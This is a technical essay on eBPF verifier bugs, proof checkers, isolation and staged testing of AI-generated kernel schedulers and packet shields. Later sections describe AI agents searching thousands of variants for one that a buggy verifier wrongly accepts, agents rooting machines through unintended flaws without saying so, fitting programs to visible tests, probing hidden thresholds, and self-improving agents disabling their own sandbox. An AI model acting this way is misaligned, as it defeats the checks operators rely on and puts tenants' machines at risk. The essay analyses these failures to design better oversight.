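A real bug of this kind, listed as CVE-2017-16995 in a public catalogue of security flaws, came from a mistake in sign extension, according to the blogger Voss. When a processor copies a negative 32-bit number into a 64-bit register, it can fill the upper half with ones, which keeps the number negative, or with zeros, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. If the verifier uses one method and the processor uses the other, everything the verifier works out from that number may be wrong. The bug let an ordinary user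 become root on the standard kernels of several distributions.

Pruning can fail even if the arithmetic is right. If the verifier compares two paths but ignores a register that the program reads later, it may skip the path where that register holds a dangerous value.

The verifier's rules also have to keep up with new kernel features. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Linux 5.8 added a new type of pointer that may be null. Programs must not do arithmetic on such a pointer before checking that it isn't null. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of forbidden types, but nobody had added the new type to the list. After some arithmetic, the verifier could record that a register held 0 when it actually held a different number. An attacker could use this mismatch to read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

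#### Faults after the check

The verifier checks bytecode, but the processor runs the machine code that the just-in-time compiler makes from it. On LoongArch, a Chinese processor family, this compiler added an instruction after every function call to copy the return value into another register. This was correct after a call to a kernel helper, but when a program called one of its own functions, the result was already in the right register and the copy overwrote it. As a result, one of the kernel's test programs read from the wrong address and crashed the kernel. The bytecode was correct, so a better verifier would also have accepted it.

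More often, the fault is in kernel code that the eBPF program calls. One function holds a lock on a map of network sockets while deleting entries from it. The function was not designed to handle hardware interrupts during that time, but an eBPF program can call it from code that runs in such an interrupt. One processor could then hold the map's lock while waiting for one of the scheduler's locks, and another could hold that scheduler lock while waiting for the map's, so neither could continue. In another case, a program used a permitted helper to shorten a network packet. The kernel crashed because it tried to release the removed part as ordinary memory, when it had come from a special pool.

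In June 2024, a few weeks before the CrowdStrike outage, Red Hat warned customers that some servers panicked after booting a particular Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 kernel. It identified the process involved as falcon-sensor, CrowdStrike's security sensor. The sensor was reportedly running in the mode that uses eBPF instead of CrowdStrike's own kernel module. If so, the kernel had accepted a program that it couldn't run safely, and customers couldn't tell this from the verifier's result.

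### Where the known flaws are

Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF flaws dating from 2016 to 2025. About two-thirds were in the runtime, the kernel code that runs eBPF programs and the functions they call. Their two breakdowns by component give different counts of runtime flaws, 1,851 and 1,577, but the second covers only 2,234 flaws. The shares are similar: 67% and 71% for the runtime, 19% and 17% for the verifier, and 8% and 7% for the just-in-time compiler. The rest were in tools outside the kernel.

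The researchers then worked out the cause of each flaw in a sample of 642:

| Where the fault was | Kind of fault | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Ranges of numbers | 30 |
| Verifier | Pointer types | 29 |
| Verifier | Merging or pruning paths, or rewriting the program | 21 |
| Verifier | Wrong assumptions about what a helper does | 14 |
| Verifier | Other coding errors | 20 |
| Just-in-time compiler | Faulty translation or memory handling | 54 |
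| Runtime | Locks and timing | 135 |
| Runtime | Older kernel code that eBPF made reachable | 100 |
| Runtime | Objects freed too early or never | 80 |
| Runtime | Helpers, maps and other eBPF code | 105 |
| Tools outside the kernel | Various | 43 |
| Between components | Mismatched assumptions | 11 |

A perfect verifier and a perfect compiler would have prevented 168 of these flaws, about a quarter. The true share may differ somewhat, because the sample omits rare kinds of flaw and includes extra examples of some other kinds.

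Voss cites an academic study in which 28 of 41 eBPF vulnerabilities were memory errors, and calls this the class of bug that the verifier exists to make impossible. That is a little unfair, because memory errors are also the largest group among the flaws that Chen and colleagues found in the runtime, whose code the verifier doesn't check. However, a verifier bug can be worse than its share of the total suggests, because it may let a program's author break the memory rules at will, while many runtime bugs only cause a crash under rare conditions.

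The total also needs careful interpretation, because about 88% of the entries come from kernel developers' fixes and only 197 come from the public vulnerability database. Many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, or may require privileges that an attacker wouldn't have. The researchers checked 600 entries by hand and found that 96.7% belonged in the collection. In a separate check of 200 fixes, 5% were duplicates.

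#### Why random testing misses the verifier's mistakes

A fix often doesn't record how the bug was found. Automatic testing found some of these bugs, and 130 entries come only from syzbot, a service that continually tests Linux with a tool named Syzkaller. Syzkaller generates sequences of system calls, keeps those that reach new kernel code, varies them and waits for a crash.

Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller for 72 hours on Linux 5.10, a version for which they had collected 514 flaws. Syzkaller executed about 140 million test programs and produced three kinds of crash. All three happened because one thread used a ring buffer while another was freeing it. Syzkaller found no flaws in the verifier or the compiler, although it had executed 47% of the verifier's main file and 53% of the compiler's.

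Of the 140 million tests, 4,165 reached new code. Only 642 of those tried to load an eBPF program, and 368 programs passed the verifier. More than nine in ten of the attempts used two program types, both simple network filters. Two attempts used the type that sched_ext schedulers now belong to, and none used a security hook like the one for Cloudflare's shield. A longer run or another setup might have found more, but most of the progress came in the first ten hours.

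A testing tool that relies on crashes will usually miss the verifier's mistakes about number ranges. If the verifier records a maximum of 15 where the real maximum is 16, nothing crashes until a program uses the wrong value to reach forbidden memory. Google's Buzzer checks directly for one such error, wrong ranges that let a program access memory outside its bounds, but it covers only one program type and one kind of map.

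### Checking the verifier's own reasoning

Two research tools look for wrong conclusions by the verifier instead of crashes. *Verifying the Verifier* (2023) describes one of them, Agni, which Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues built to check the verifier's range arithmetic by proof. If x lies in the recorded range A and y lies in the recorded range B, then x + y must lie in the range that the verifier calculates for the sum. The same must hold for subtraction, shifts, comparisons and other operations, and for the record of known bits as well as the minimum and maximum.

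Agni translates the kernel's C code for each operation into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for numbers that break the rule. If the solver proves there are none, the operation is sound for every possible input, which testing could not establish. If it finds some, Agni tries to build a small eBPF program that demonstrates the error. The researchers checked 16 kernel versions from 4.14 to 5.19, found new bugs in older versions, and proved the range analysis in the newest one sound.

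Agni's proof is strong evidence about a narrow part of the verifier. In the sample above, range errors caused 30 of the 114 verifier flaws. The proof doesn't cover pointer types, pruning or assumptions about helpers, and someone has to repeat it whenever the arithmetic changes.

Sun and Su's *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (2024) covers more of the verifier but proves less. Suppose the verifier has accepted a program, and a register holds 7 at some point when the program runs. The paper's tool adds a branch there that performs a forbidden operation if the register equals 7. A sound verifier must reject the modified program, since the branch can run. If the verifier being tested accepts the program, it has wrongly ruled out the value 7, and the tool has found a bug even if nothing crashes.

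In one month, this method found 15 previously unknown logic bugs, two of which an attacker could use to gain higher privileges. Developers had fixed ten by the time of publication. The method can't show that no bugs remain, because it tests only the values that occur in the runs it tries, but it is well suited to errors outside Agni's proof. Finding this many bugs so quickly in a component that many people had already examined suggests that there were more to find.

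### Letting a program bring its own proof

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. Developers can make it accept more of them by adding analysis to the kernel, but each addition can introduce new bugs. Proof-carrying code can avoid this by moving the difficult reasoning out of the kernel. Other software produces a proof that the program is safe, and the kernel only has to check that each step follows.

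Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that needs such a proof. It records two lists of function calls in one 800-byte buffer. The first list takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The program then writes the second list directly after the first and allows it at most 800 − u bytes. The second list therefore ends no later than byte

u + (800 − u) = 800.

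The verifier records that the second list starts between 0 and 800 and that its length is also between 0 and 800, but it doesn't track how the two numbers depend on each other. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

With proof-carrying eBPF, the verifier doesn't stop there. It writes down the formula

P ∧ ¬C,

where P describes how execution can reach this point and C is the safety condition, in this case that the write ends by byte 800. The formula says that the program gets here and the write goes too far. If no values can make it true, the write is safe. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula is contradictory. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

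In one version of the idea, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), the kernel pauses the check and asks ordinary software for a proof. In the other, the compiler prepares the proofs in advance and stores them in the program's file. According to Cai and colleagues, the two projects have let the verifier accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

If the verifier rejects a correct program because of its own limits, the model that wrote the program could attach a proof instead of changing the code until the error goes away. This could remove one reason for models to make harmful repairs.

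#### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

The kernel can't trust whoever supplies the proof, so it depends on the checker being correct. BCF's checker is about 5,000 lines of C. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe it mathematically, they found 13 previously unknown bugs. Some of its algebraic rules were false. For some kinds of proof step, it accepted the stated conclusion without checking that it followed from the premises. Other bugs let the checker itself access memory out of bounds. The researchers showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

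Their replacement, Keel, accepts proofs in the same format. They wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula is contradictory. They then wrote a C version of about 6,600 lines and proved that it accepts only proofs that the Lean version accepts, and that it doesn't misuse or leak memory. Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to input size, so a small malicious proof can't tie up the kernel for long.

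In tests, Keel rejected the forged proofs. From a test set of 1,891 proofs, it accepted every one that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had refused. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall, so the usual objection that verified software is too slow doesn't seem to apply here. The drawback was the effort of writing the proofs of Keel's own correctness, although kernel developers can add new algebraic rules without redoing most of them.

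Keel doesn't guarantee that the rest of the verifier is sound. It assumes that the verifier generated the right formula, that the C compiler is correct, and that the researchers accurately described C and the kernel's functions. If the verifier omits a possible path or incorrectly models what a helper returns, an unsafe program can still have a valid proof. Proof-carrying eBPF is mainly a remedy for wrongly rejected programs, and Keel prevents it from giving unsafe programs another way into the kernel.

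### Moving the checks into Rust

Jia, Qin and colleagues built Rex, a system that does without the verifier. They argued for it partly with their 72 examples of developers reworking safe programs to get the verifier to accept them. In Rex, programmers write in safe Rust, and a small runtime in the kernel handles what the Rust compiler can't prove, such as whether the stack will overflow. The runtime also cleans up after errors and can end a program that runs too long.

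With Rex, a programmer gets errors about the source code instead of a log of register states. This should help models too, since many of the repairs in the previous section failed because the error message didn't identify the real fault. Jia, Qin and colleagues report that Rex programs perform about as well as eBPF programs.

The main drawback is that the kernel no longer examines the finished program, so operators have to trust the compiler, the runtime and the library that connects Rust to the kernel. Cai and colleagues object that this greatly increases the amount of code whose bugs could compromise the machine. Existing eBPF programs would also need rewriting.

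Rust lets programmers mark parts of a program as unsafe, which turns off some of the compiler's checks. An agent that compiles its own Rust program could use this to avoid those checks, or it could change the compiler. To prevent this, the operator would need to compile the source on a machine outside the agent's control, with unsafe code forbidden, and have the kernel accept only programs signed by that machine. With eBPF, the kernel does its own check regardless of who compiled the program.

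### Isolating programs after they load

Isolation limits the damage when the verifier misses an error. In software-based isolation, a tool adds instructions around the program's memory accesses to keep every address within the program's own region. If the verifier calculates that an index is at most 15 but it reaches 16 when the program runs, the added instructions work on the actual address and keep the write away from the rest of the kernel.

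Lim, Han and Pasquier tested a prototype sandbox, SandBPF, in *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023). SandBPF stopped attacks that the verifier had missed and slowed web servers by 0% to 10%. Lim, Prasad and colleagues followed it with *SafeBPF* (2024), which can also use memory tagging, a feature of some Arm processors. The processor attaches a small tag to each block of memory and blocks access through a pointer with a different tag. SafeBPF slowed whole applications by up to 4% in their tests.

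An operator might accept a 4% overhead on a server that runs generated programs, but it would be constant, and the event it guards against is rare. Isolation also protects only against what the program does directly, because any helper it calls runs outside the isolated region with full kernel privileges. It would not prevent the deadlock in the socket map or the crash when the kernel released part of a packet. In the sample of 642 flaws, locking and timing faults alone outnumber all the verifier's faults.

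### Can static verification keep up?

Jia, Sahu and colleagues argued in 2023 that verifying kernel extensions is untenable. The verifier has to model every feature that eBPF programs may use, and the kernel keeps adding features. In Linux 5.8, for example, rules that had been correct became unsafe because they didn't cover a new pointer type. The verifier also becomes more complex, and so harder to check, as developers extend it to accept more programs. And it doesn't check the code inside the helper functions that programs call.

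Part of this has a reasonable answer. Agni works from the kernel's source code, so developers can rerun it for each version. Keel shows that a component can accept more programs without relying on an unverified analysis. Unlike run-time protection, a check before loading, when it works, keeps a dangerous program from starting, so the kernel doesn't need to clean up locks and half-finished changes.

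The evidence favours static verification for number ranges and memory bounds, where the rules are mathematically precise. It gives much less support for relying on the verifier alone, because two-thirds of the known flaws are in runtime code. The alternatives don't remove most of those flaws either. A Rust program that deletes a socket from a map would still depend on the kernel taking its locks in the right order, unless someone rewrote that kernel code too. Operators can reduce this risk most directly by allowing fewer helpers and program types, which limits the kernel functions where a program could trigger a bug.

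### When the author can submit thousands of variants

An agent can keep trying to get a program past the verifier all night, whereas a person usually stops after a few attempts. If a repair loop rewards acceptance, the agent searches for any program the verifier accepts, including unsafe programs it accepts only because of a bug.

Suppose that one in 100,000 variants happens to pass because of a verifier bug. An engineer who tries 20 variants has a 0.02% chance of hitting one. With 100,000 variants, the chance is

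1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The rate is invented, and variants of one program resemble each other, so the real chance could be far lower. But a capable model can read the verifier's source code and the log of each rejection instead of searching at random.

OpenAI showed in October 2026 how far a directed search can go. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, one run of its automated system found 948 flaws in Linux that let a local user gain higher privileges, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The system also wrote patches for them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages:

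1. Agents selected the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code.
2. Other agents examined that code for 12 hours and reported 2,308 possible bugs.
3. A further group reproduced 1,724 of these in isolated virtual machines.
4. The last group attacked machines with the normal protections of a Linux distribution and produced 1,169 working exploits, which came from 948 separate flaws.

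The count comes from OpenAI, though human researchers review each exploit before reporting it. Ten days after the run began, kernel developers had added fixes for 61 of the flaws to the official source, which supports the claim that many are real.

Help Net Security doesn't report how many of the 948 flaws are in eBPF. There may be few, because the scanning agents concentrated on code that ordinary users can reach, and most distributions don't let ordinary users load eBPF programs. A low count wouldn't show that it's safe to give an agent permission to load programs, because that permission lets it reach the verifier and the compiler, which the scan may have largely skipped.

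In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, each supposedly through an assigned flaw. Human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agent had become root through a different, unknown flaw. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check. An agent that has to get a scheduler accepted could likewise find an unintended way to succeed, and might not report it.

Keeping the full history of an agent's attempts helps operators judge a program that the verifier has accepted. A program that passed on the third try, after the agent added a missing bounds check, is less suspicious than one that passed on the 900th after a series of odd changes to its arithmetic. Operators can also submit the final program to a newer verifier, which may reject what an older one wrongly accepted. Limiting how often the agent may submit programs to the production kernel would do little, because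 the agent can try as many variants as it likes on the same kernel in the virtual machine it uses for experiments.

OpenAI also recommends separating users more strongly, with tools such as Firecracker, which runs workloads in small virtual machines, and gVisor, which handles many of a container's system calls outside the host kernel. If each user has a separate kernel, a generated program that breaks one kernel harms only that user, unless it also escapes the virtual machine.

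The same search can help defenders, because developers can fix every flaw that OpenAI reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on November 8 that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. But a fix for the verifier normally reaches a server only with a new kernel and a reboot. On a fleet with a four-week reboot cycle, like Cloudflare's, some machines could keep the faulty verifier for a month after the patch is published, and during that time attackers and agents can read the patch to find the mistake.

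## Testing a generated program before it reaches every machine

Even a verifier with no bugs can't tell whether a scheduler is fair or a shield lets legitimate customers through. To find out, an operator has to run the program, and running it on a busy server puts tenants at risk. Operators can reduce that risk with a series of checks that exposes the program to real work gradually:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
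|---|---|---|
| Static rules for this kind of program | A queue that no code ever empties, or a helper the job doesn't need | Harm that depends on how busy the machine is |
| Disposable virtual machine | Crashes, stalls, and starvation under prepared workloads | Real traffic, real hardware and other vendors' programs |
| Observe-only run on live machines | Legitimate requests that a shield would refuse | Attacks that nobody attempts during the run |
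| Canary deployment, a release to a few machines first | Failures and slowdowns under real work | Rare faults, and harm that nobody measures |
| Wider release in stages | Rarer faults | Harm that nobody measures |

Static rules use the fewest resources because they check a program without running it. Operators know what a program is for, so they can add stricter rules than the kernel's. For example, they can reject a program meant to protect one UDP port if it rewrites packets, or a scheduler if it lacks code to empty every queue it fills.

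Such rules can't predict how long a task will wait, because that depends on the machine's load. The scheduler that always serves the web service first does little harm on a quiet machine but a lot on a busy one. A static rule can only require a guarantee that holds under any load, such as serving the background queue at least every 20 milliseconds.

### SchedCP's Execution Verifier

SchedCP combines most of these checks in one component, the Execution Verifier. Zheng and colleagues describe five stages:

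1. The kernel's verifier checks memory safety and termination.
2. A modified version of PREVAIL, an eBPF verifier that runs outside the kernel, looks for scheduling faults such as starvation and unfairness.
3. SchedCP compiles the scheduler and tests its correctness and performance in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.
4. If the scheduler passes, SchedCP issues a signed deployment token.
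5. The scheduler goes to a canary deployment. If performance drops, a circuit breaker automatically restores the last scheduler that worked.

The agent uses the results to revise its code, and it doesn't need root to deploy a scheduler. The design is sensible, but the paper doesn't explain which patterns the checks for starvation and unfairness detect. The token must also identify the exact program that passed, for instance by its hash, or an agent could test one program and deploy another.

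The published results measure speed and cost. On a large server, an agent running Claude Opus 4 chose and configured an existing scheduler that cut the time to compile a small Linux kernel from 13.57 to 8.31 seconds. After three rounds of feedback, the agent had switched to another scheduler, and the build ran 1.79 times as fast as under EEVDF. For eight batch workloads, the agent wrote schedulers that started the longest job first, and the batches finished 20% sooner on average. Analysing each workload cost about $0.15.

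Performance tests matter because the kernel can accept a scheduler that is worse for a particular job, and only measurement can show this. On a smaller machine, the agent's first choice for a scheduling benchmark was an existing scheduler written by people. The kernel accepted it, but compared with EEVDF, it raised the 99th-percentile latency from 40.3 to 46.1 milliseconds and cut throughput from 910 to 741 requests per second. After three rounds, the agent found a scheduler that achieved 19.1 milliseconds and 1,452 requests per second.

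Even in the fourth version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues don't report how many faulty schedulers the Execution Verifier caught, how many it missed or how many good ones it rejected. The project's page, eunomia-bpf's *SchedCP*, doesn't give these counts either. In October 2025 the page described the project as experimental and a benchmark as still in progress.

It is also unclear from that page how much of the design users could run. The page lists a tool that creates and verifies schedulers, but none for micro-VM tests, deployment tokens or canaries, though those stages may exist elsewhere in the code. Users are also instructed to put their administrator password in an environment variable, which an agent started from the same shell could normally read. An agent with that password effectively has root, whatever access the paper's design was meant to give it.

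The Execution Verifier's design is plausible, but its error rate is unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly simply by planting known faults in some schedulers, mixing them with sound ones and counting the mistakes at each stage, much as Dasu and colleagues did when they tested Heimdall.

### What a virtual machine test can show

ktstr, an early-stage test tool for Linux schedulers, gives a more detailed picture of the virtual machine stage. Its documentation explains why ordinary unit tests, which run small pieces of code in isolation, aren't enough. A scheduler's behaviour depends on the arrangement of processors, the cgroups, the workload and the kernel version, and much of that exists only inside a running kernel.

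ktstr therefore boots a new virtual machine for every test, so a failure in one test can't affect the next. The author specifies the processors, the cgroups and the work that each cgroup does. ktstr can repeat the same test on machines with 4 to 252 virtual processors and on several kernels. It checks for starvation, unequal processor time and tasks that run outside their assigned processors. The sample tests take 11 to 14 seconds each, so 200 combinations would take about 40 minutes one after another.

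A scheduler that loads on the developer's machine may not load on an older server, because both the verifier and the scheduling functions change between kernel versions. It is therefore worth testing on several kernels. ktstr's *Test a New Scheduler* shows how to list the supported kernels and run the verifier on each one.

Virtual machines are less effective at finding faults that depend on exact timing. In *kSTEP*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in Linux CPU schedulers and found them hard to observe and even harder to trigger. Their tool controls the events that invoke the scheduler and replays them in the same order on isolated processors, so each run produces the same trace. They used it to reproduce seven known bugs and find four new ones. A generated scheduler may run for an hour under ordinary load without failing only because the sequence of events that breaks it did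 not occur.

A test can also end too soon. In an example from Hillion and Hodges's *Writing production ready schedulers with sched_ext*, the kernel took about 30 seconds to remove a scheduler that had stalled, so a ten-second benchmark would have finished without finding a kernel error. ktstr measures the longest time each worker goes without running, and its sample failure report flags a gap of 3.5 seconds. But the batch job that gets 5% of the processor could pass both this check and the kernel's.

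#### When the test is wrong

Some unfairness is normal over short periods, so a test needs a tolerance. One test in ktstr runs eight workers on four processors in bursts of a millisecond. Under EEVDF, the spread in the workers' processor time often exceeds 15% even when nothing is wrong, so the test's limit is 80%. This limit avoids false alarms, but the spread check then catches only a worker that is completely starved.

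A tight limit can instead cause a test to fail when the scheduler works correctly. One of the kernel's own tests requires a sched_ext task to get at least 4% of a processor that it shares with a real-time task, which normally takes precedence. In *selftests/sched_ext*, Solodrai describes a run in which the task got 2.86%, so the test failed, though the scheduler wasn't at fault. The real-time task had taken 110 milliseconds to get ready, and the measurement included that delay.

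Tests can also contain programming errors. A June change to the Linux kernel (2026) fixed a sched_ext test that had success and failure reversed. After moving a task to a processor's queue, the test tried to dispatch another, and when the move failed, it skipped the fallback. If experienced kernel developers can make this mistake, a model that writes its own tests can too.

A test should also be able to return no verdict. ktstr reports "inconclusive" when it can't calculate a ratio, for example because a workload did nothing. If a release system counts that as a pass, it will approve every scheduler when the benchmark is broken.

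Measuring how well a scheduler works is harder than checking whether it stalls. Hillion and Hodges ask, "Did the scheduler make the right decision?" and warn that benchmarks can easily mislead. A scheduler can handle more requests per second while making some of them wait much longer. The acceptance rule therefore has to state which losses are tolerable and who may bear them.

### MorphSched's acceptance rule

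Zhang and colleagues built MorphSched's rule around two measurements. Before generating a scheduler, MorphSched runs the foreground program and the background job together under EEVDF. Let L₀ be the foreground program's 99th-percentile latency in that run, L its latency under the generated scheduler, and α the fraction of L₀ that the new scheduler has to reach. The foreground violation is

F = max(0, (L − αL₀) / αL₀).

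The background shortfall defined earlier, here called B, is zero if the job keeps at least the share ρ of its EEVDF throughput, and otherwise equals the missing part of that share.

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if F = 0 and B = 0. In one comparison with a processor-heavy background job, Redis had a 99th-percentile latency of 10.06 milliseconds under EEVDF and 6.40 under the generated scheduler. Suppose the target was 70% of the EEVDF latency and the background job had to keep 85% of its throughput. The latency limit is then 0.70 × 10.06 = 7.04 milliseconds. Three possible schedulers give these results:

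| Redis latency | Background throughput kept | F | B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.40 ms | 98% | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| 5.00 ms | 40% | 0 | 0.45 | Reject |
| 8.00 ms | 100% | 0.14 | 0 | Reject |

The second scheduler is the fastest for Redis, so a rule that targeted only Redis performance would choose it. MorphSched rejects it because the background job loses more than half of its throughput. MorphSched also gives each rejected scheduler a score, which shows the model which attempts came closest, but a scheduler must still meet both conditions to pass. If no attempt passes, the safe choice in production is to stay with EEVDF.

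If a third tenant runs a nightly report on the same machine, the first scheduler slows the report to 10% of its normal speed. F and B are still zero, because neither formula includes the report, and MorphSched accepts the scheduler.

The obvious remedy is to calculate each tenant's shortfall and require all of them to be zero, since an average could hide one tenant's loss behind another's gain. A shared server's operator often can't measure a tenant's useful work, but can measure how much processor time each cgroup gets and how long its tasks wait. SchedX-Agent, an entry in an operating system competition, records both for the cgroups it manages. Processor time is an imperfect substitute, because a job can get its usual share and still run slowly if other work keeps pushing its data out of the processor's cache.

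#### How much the threshold matters

ρ is a policy choice, and different choices lead to opposite decisions. SchedX-Agent requires background work to keep only 25% of its progress. In its developers' own tests, it passed a policy that left the background job 27.19%. With MorphSched's 85% for Redis, the shortfall would be about 0.58 and the same policy would fail.

A 25% floor may be fine for a company's own overnight jobs, but a customer who pays for half of a server would probably see it as an outage. The owners of the background work should therefore help set the floor, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

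#### What MorphSched achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested four foreground programs on five machines, running each program alone and alongside each of five background jobs, for a total of 120 configurations. The generated schedulers improved the main foreground measure in every configuration, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. The average gain was 40.6% on the physical machine and between 18.5% and 29.7% on the four virtual ones. Virtualisation may not be the reason, because the processors also differed, but the variation shows that a gain measured on a test machine may not carry over to production.

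There is less evidence on background work. The range of 89.9% to 116.3% given earlier comes from one kind of background job, a processor stress test. The paper has no equivalent table for the jobs that strained memory or the cache, compressed files, or compiled a kernel.

Improving the slowest 1% of requests sometimes made the others slower. In 9 of 90 cases, the average latency of Redis, Nginx or Memcached rose by up to 8.7% even though 99th-percentile latency fell. MorphSched's rule doesn't limit average latency for these services, so it can accept a scheduler that increases it.

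The size of the gains is also uncertain. For Redis with a processor-heavy background job, different parts of the paper report reductions of about 23%, 36% and 47%. Another selected case shows a gain of 97%, above the stated maximum of 87.3%. These discrepancies may come from different machines or runs. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the charts have no error bars, so small differences are weak evidence.

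A scheduler's reputation doesn't show whether it will beat a generated one on a particular workload, so operators need to test both. In the Redis case above, two schedulers written by people beat the one MorphSched generated, so an operator could have had a better result without generating anything. But when a processor benchmark ran alongside a kernel build, the five existing schedulers achieved 54% to 66% of EEVDF's throughput, while MorphSched's achieved 110%.

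### Keeping some tests from the agent

The scheduler that MorphSched wrote for Redis treats a task as background work if its name matches stress-ng, the program that Zhang and colleagues used to create the background load. It lowers the priority of those tasks for a short time after Redis has been active. All other tasks go into a shared queue.

The model wasn't necessarily cheating, since its instructions described the background load. But tenants don't normally run stress-ng in production. A real batch job would go into the shared queue, where the scheduler wouldn't hold it back, and Redis might lose much of its advantage. The background job kept 89.2% of its throughput in that test, but that is weak evidence of how other jobs would perform. Renaming the background program before the final test would expose the problem.

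The agent needs some tests to develop against, and the operator needs others that the agent has never seen. An agent that sees every test can fit its program to them without intending to deceive. Seeing every test also makes deliberate deception easier, because the agent knows which conditions to recognise. The hidden tests should differ from the visible ones in program names, number of processors, mix of tenants and length of run.

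SchedCP sends test results back to the agent, which uses them to revise the scheduler and records lessons for later sessions. This is useful during development, but each result also reveals something about the test, so a hidden test becomes less effective with repeated use. Even if the agent is told only whether a scheduler passed, it can find the lowest background throughput the operator will accept to within one percentage point in seven attempts. It does this by trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time, which divides the original range into 2⁷ = 128 parts. Operators should therefore limit the number of final submissions and replace hidden tests that have produced many failures.

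The agent shouldn't write the tests alone either. If it misunderstands the request, it will probably make the same mistake in both the program and the test, so the program will pass. Kgent's incorrect rule about byte order was an error of this kind. A second model may help, but models trained on similar code can make the same mistake. The person who asked for the program is better placed to say what it must never do.

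Measurements should come from outside the program being tested. One of the four files that MorphSched's model writes defines the scheduler's own statistics, and a bug there could make starved tasks appear healthy. ktstr reads the kernel's memory from the host, without adding measuring code to the virtual machine. By default, ktstr also fails a test if the scheduler doesn't compile, so that an older copy doesn't pass by mistake.

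The agent shouldn't control the machine that runs the tests. *L3M* (2026) refers to self-improving agent systems that disabled their own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them.

### Observing before enforcing

A shield can run on live machines without blocking anything. Shirudo has a trial mode for this, and an operator can build the same thing into any shield. The one for UDP port 9000 would need a counter and a switch:

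```c
if (destination_port(udp) == 9000) {
        would_drop += 1;
        return enforce ? DROP : PASS;
}
return PASS;
```

With `enforce` set to 0, the shield counts the packets it would have dropped and lets them through. If the counter shows thousands of packets from a customer's ordinary software, the operator has found a mistake before any customer notices. For the program that drops tenant 3's packets, a count for each tenant would reveal the fault within minutes.

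An observe-only run can't show whether the shield works. If nobody attacks port 9000 during the run, the counter stays at zero for a correct shield, for the version that misses packets with longer headers, and for a program that does nothing. The operator still has to send test attacks in a virtual machine. A count of zero after one day also doesn't show whether the shield would block a legitimate operation that happens once a month.

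The run also does not show what happens after the shield refuses a request. An application might handle the failure, retry a thousand times a second or fail to start. The operator can find out only by enforcing the shield, first in a test and then on a few live machines.

The switch also needs protection, which an ordinary map doesn't provide. If the switch is part of the signed data, enforcing the shield requires a new signature. That is a natural time for a reviewer to look at the counts.

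Schedulers don't have an equivalent mode. A generated scheduler could record which task it would have chosen, but once its choice differed from the real scheduler's, the record would no longer show how the machine would behave under the generated one. SchedX-Agent has a dry run that shows the planned actions without carrying them out. A reviewer can use it to catch an action aimed at the wrong process, but not to see how the action would affect response times.

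### How much a canary can reveal

A canary deployment exposes the program to real tenants, but only a few of them. Its main weakness is arithmetic. Suppose a scheduler has a fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 machine-hours, where one machine-hour is one machine running for an hour. If the operator runs it on m machines for h hours, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ᵐʰ.

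| Machines | Hours | Machine-hours | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 24 | 240 | 21% |
| 100 | 24 | 2,400 | 91% |

Ten machines running for one hour will therefore miss this fault 99 times out of 100. If the operator then releases the scheduler to 1,000 machines, the fault will occur about once an hour. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault before that release, the operator must run the canary for about 3,000 machine-hours, which takes ten machines 12.5 days.

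By the same calculation, an operator who sees no failures in ten machine-hours can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs less often than about once every 3.3 machine-hours. At that rate, 1,000 machines would have about 300 failures an hour.

These figures apply only if the fault is equally likely to appear at any time and on any machine, which isn't true of many faults. If a fault appears only during a monthly backup, a longer canary won't find it unless the backup runs in that time. If a fault occurs only with a particular network card, the canary group must include a machine with that card. A canary group of ten varied machines is therefore usually better than one of ten identical machines.

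Several checks in a row may also provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose the virtual machine test and the canary each miss 20% of harmful schedulers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. But if both measure only Redis and one background job, both will miss harm to the third tenant, and up to 20% could get through. Measuring something different at each stage is better than repeating the same measurement on more machines.

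The canary's alarm needs to be tested separately. SchedX-Agent's demonstration removes a policy after it fails, but the developers forced the failure by requiring a 99.9% improvement in latency, which almost no policy could achieve. This checks that removal works, but not that the canary would detect a harmful policy. A better test would deploy a scheduler known to starve one test job and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

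#### Widening the release

An operator can run the program on 10 machines, then 100, then 1,000, checking the results at each step. If it runs on 100 machines for a day, the fault in the example would occur about twice on average, which is enough to notice but affects few tenants.

A shield may not be able to wait that long, because attackers may already be using the flaw. In observe-only mode, a thousand machines can collect as many machine-hours in one hour as ten machines collect in just over four days, without blocking legitimate requests. The program still runs in every kernel, so a crash or a delay would affect the whole fleet. The operator should first enforce the shield on a few machines, even if only for an hour.

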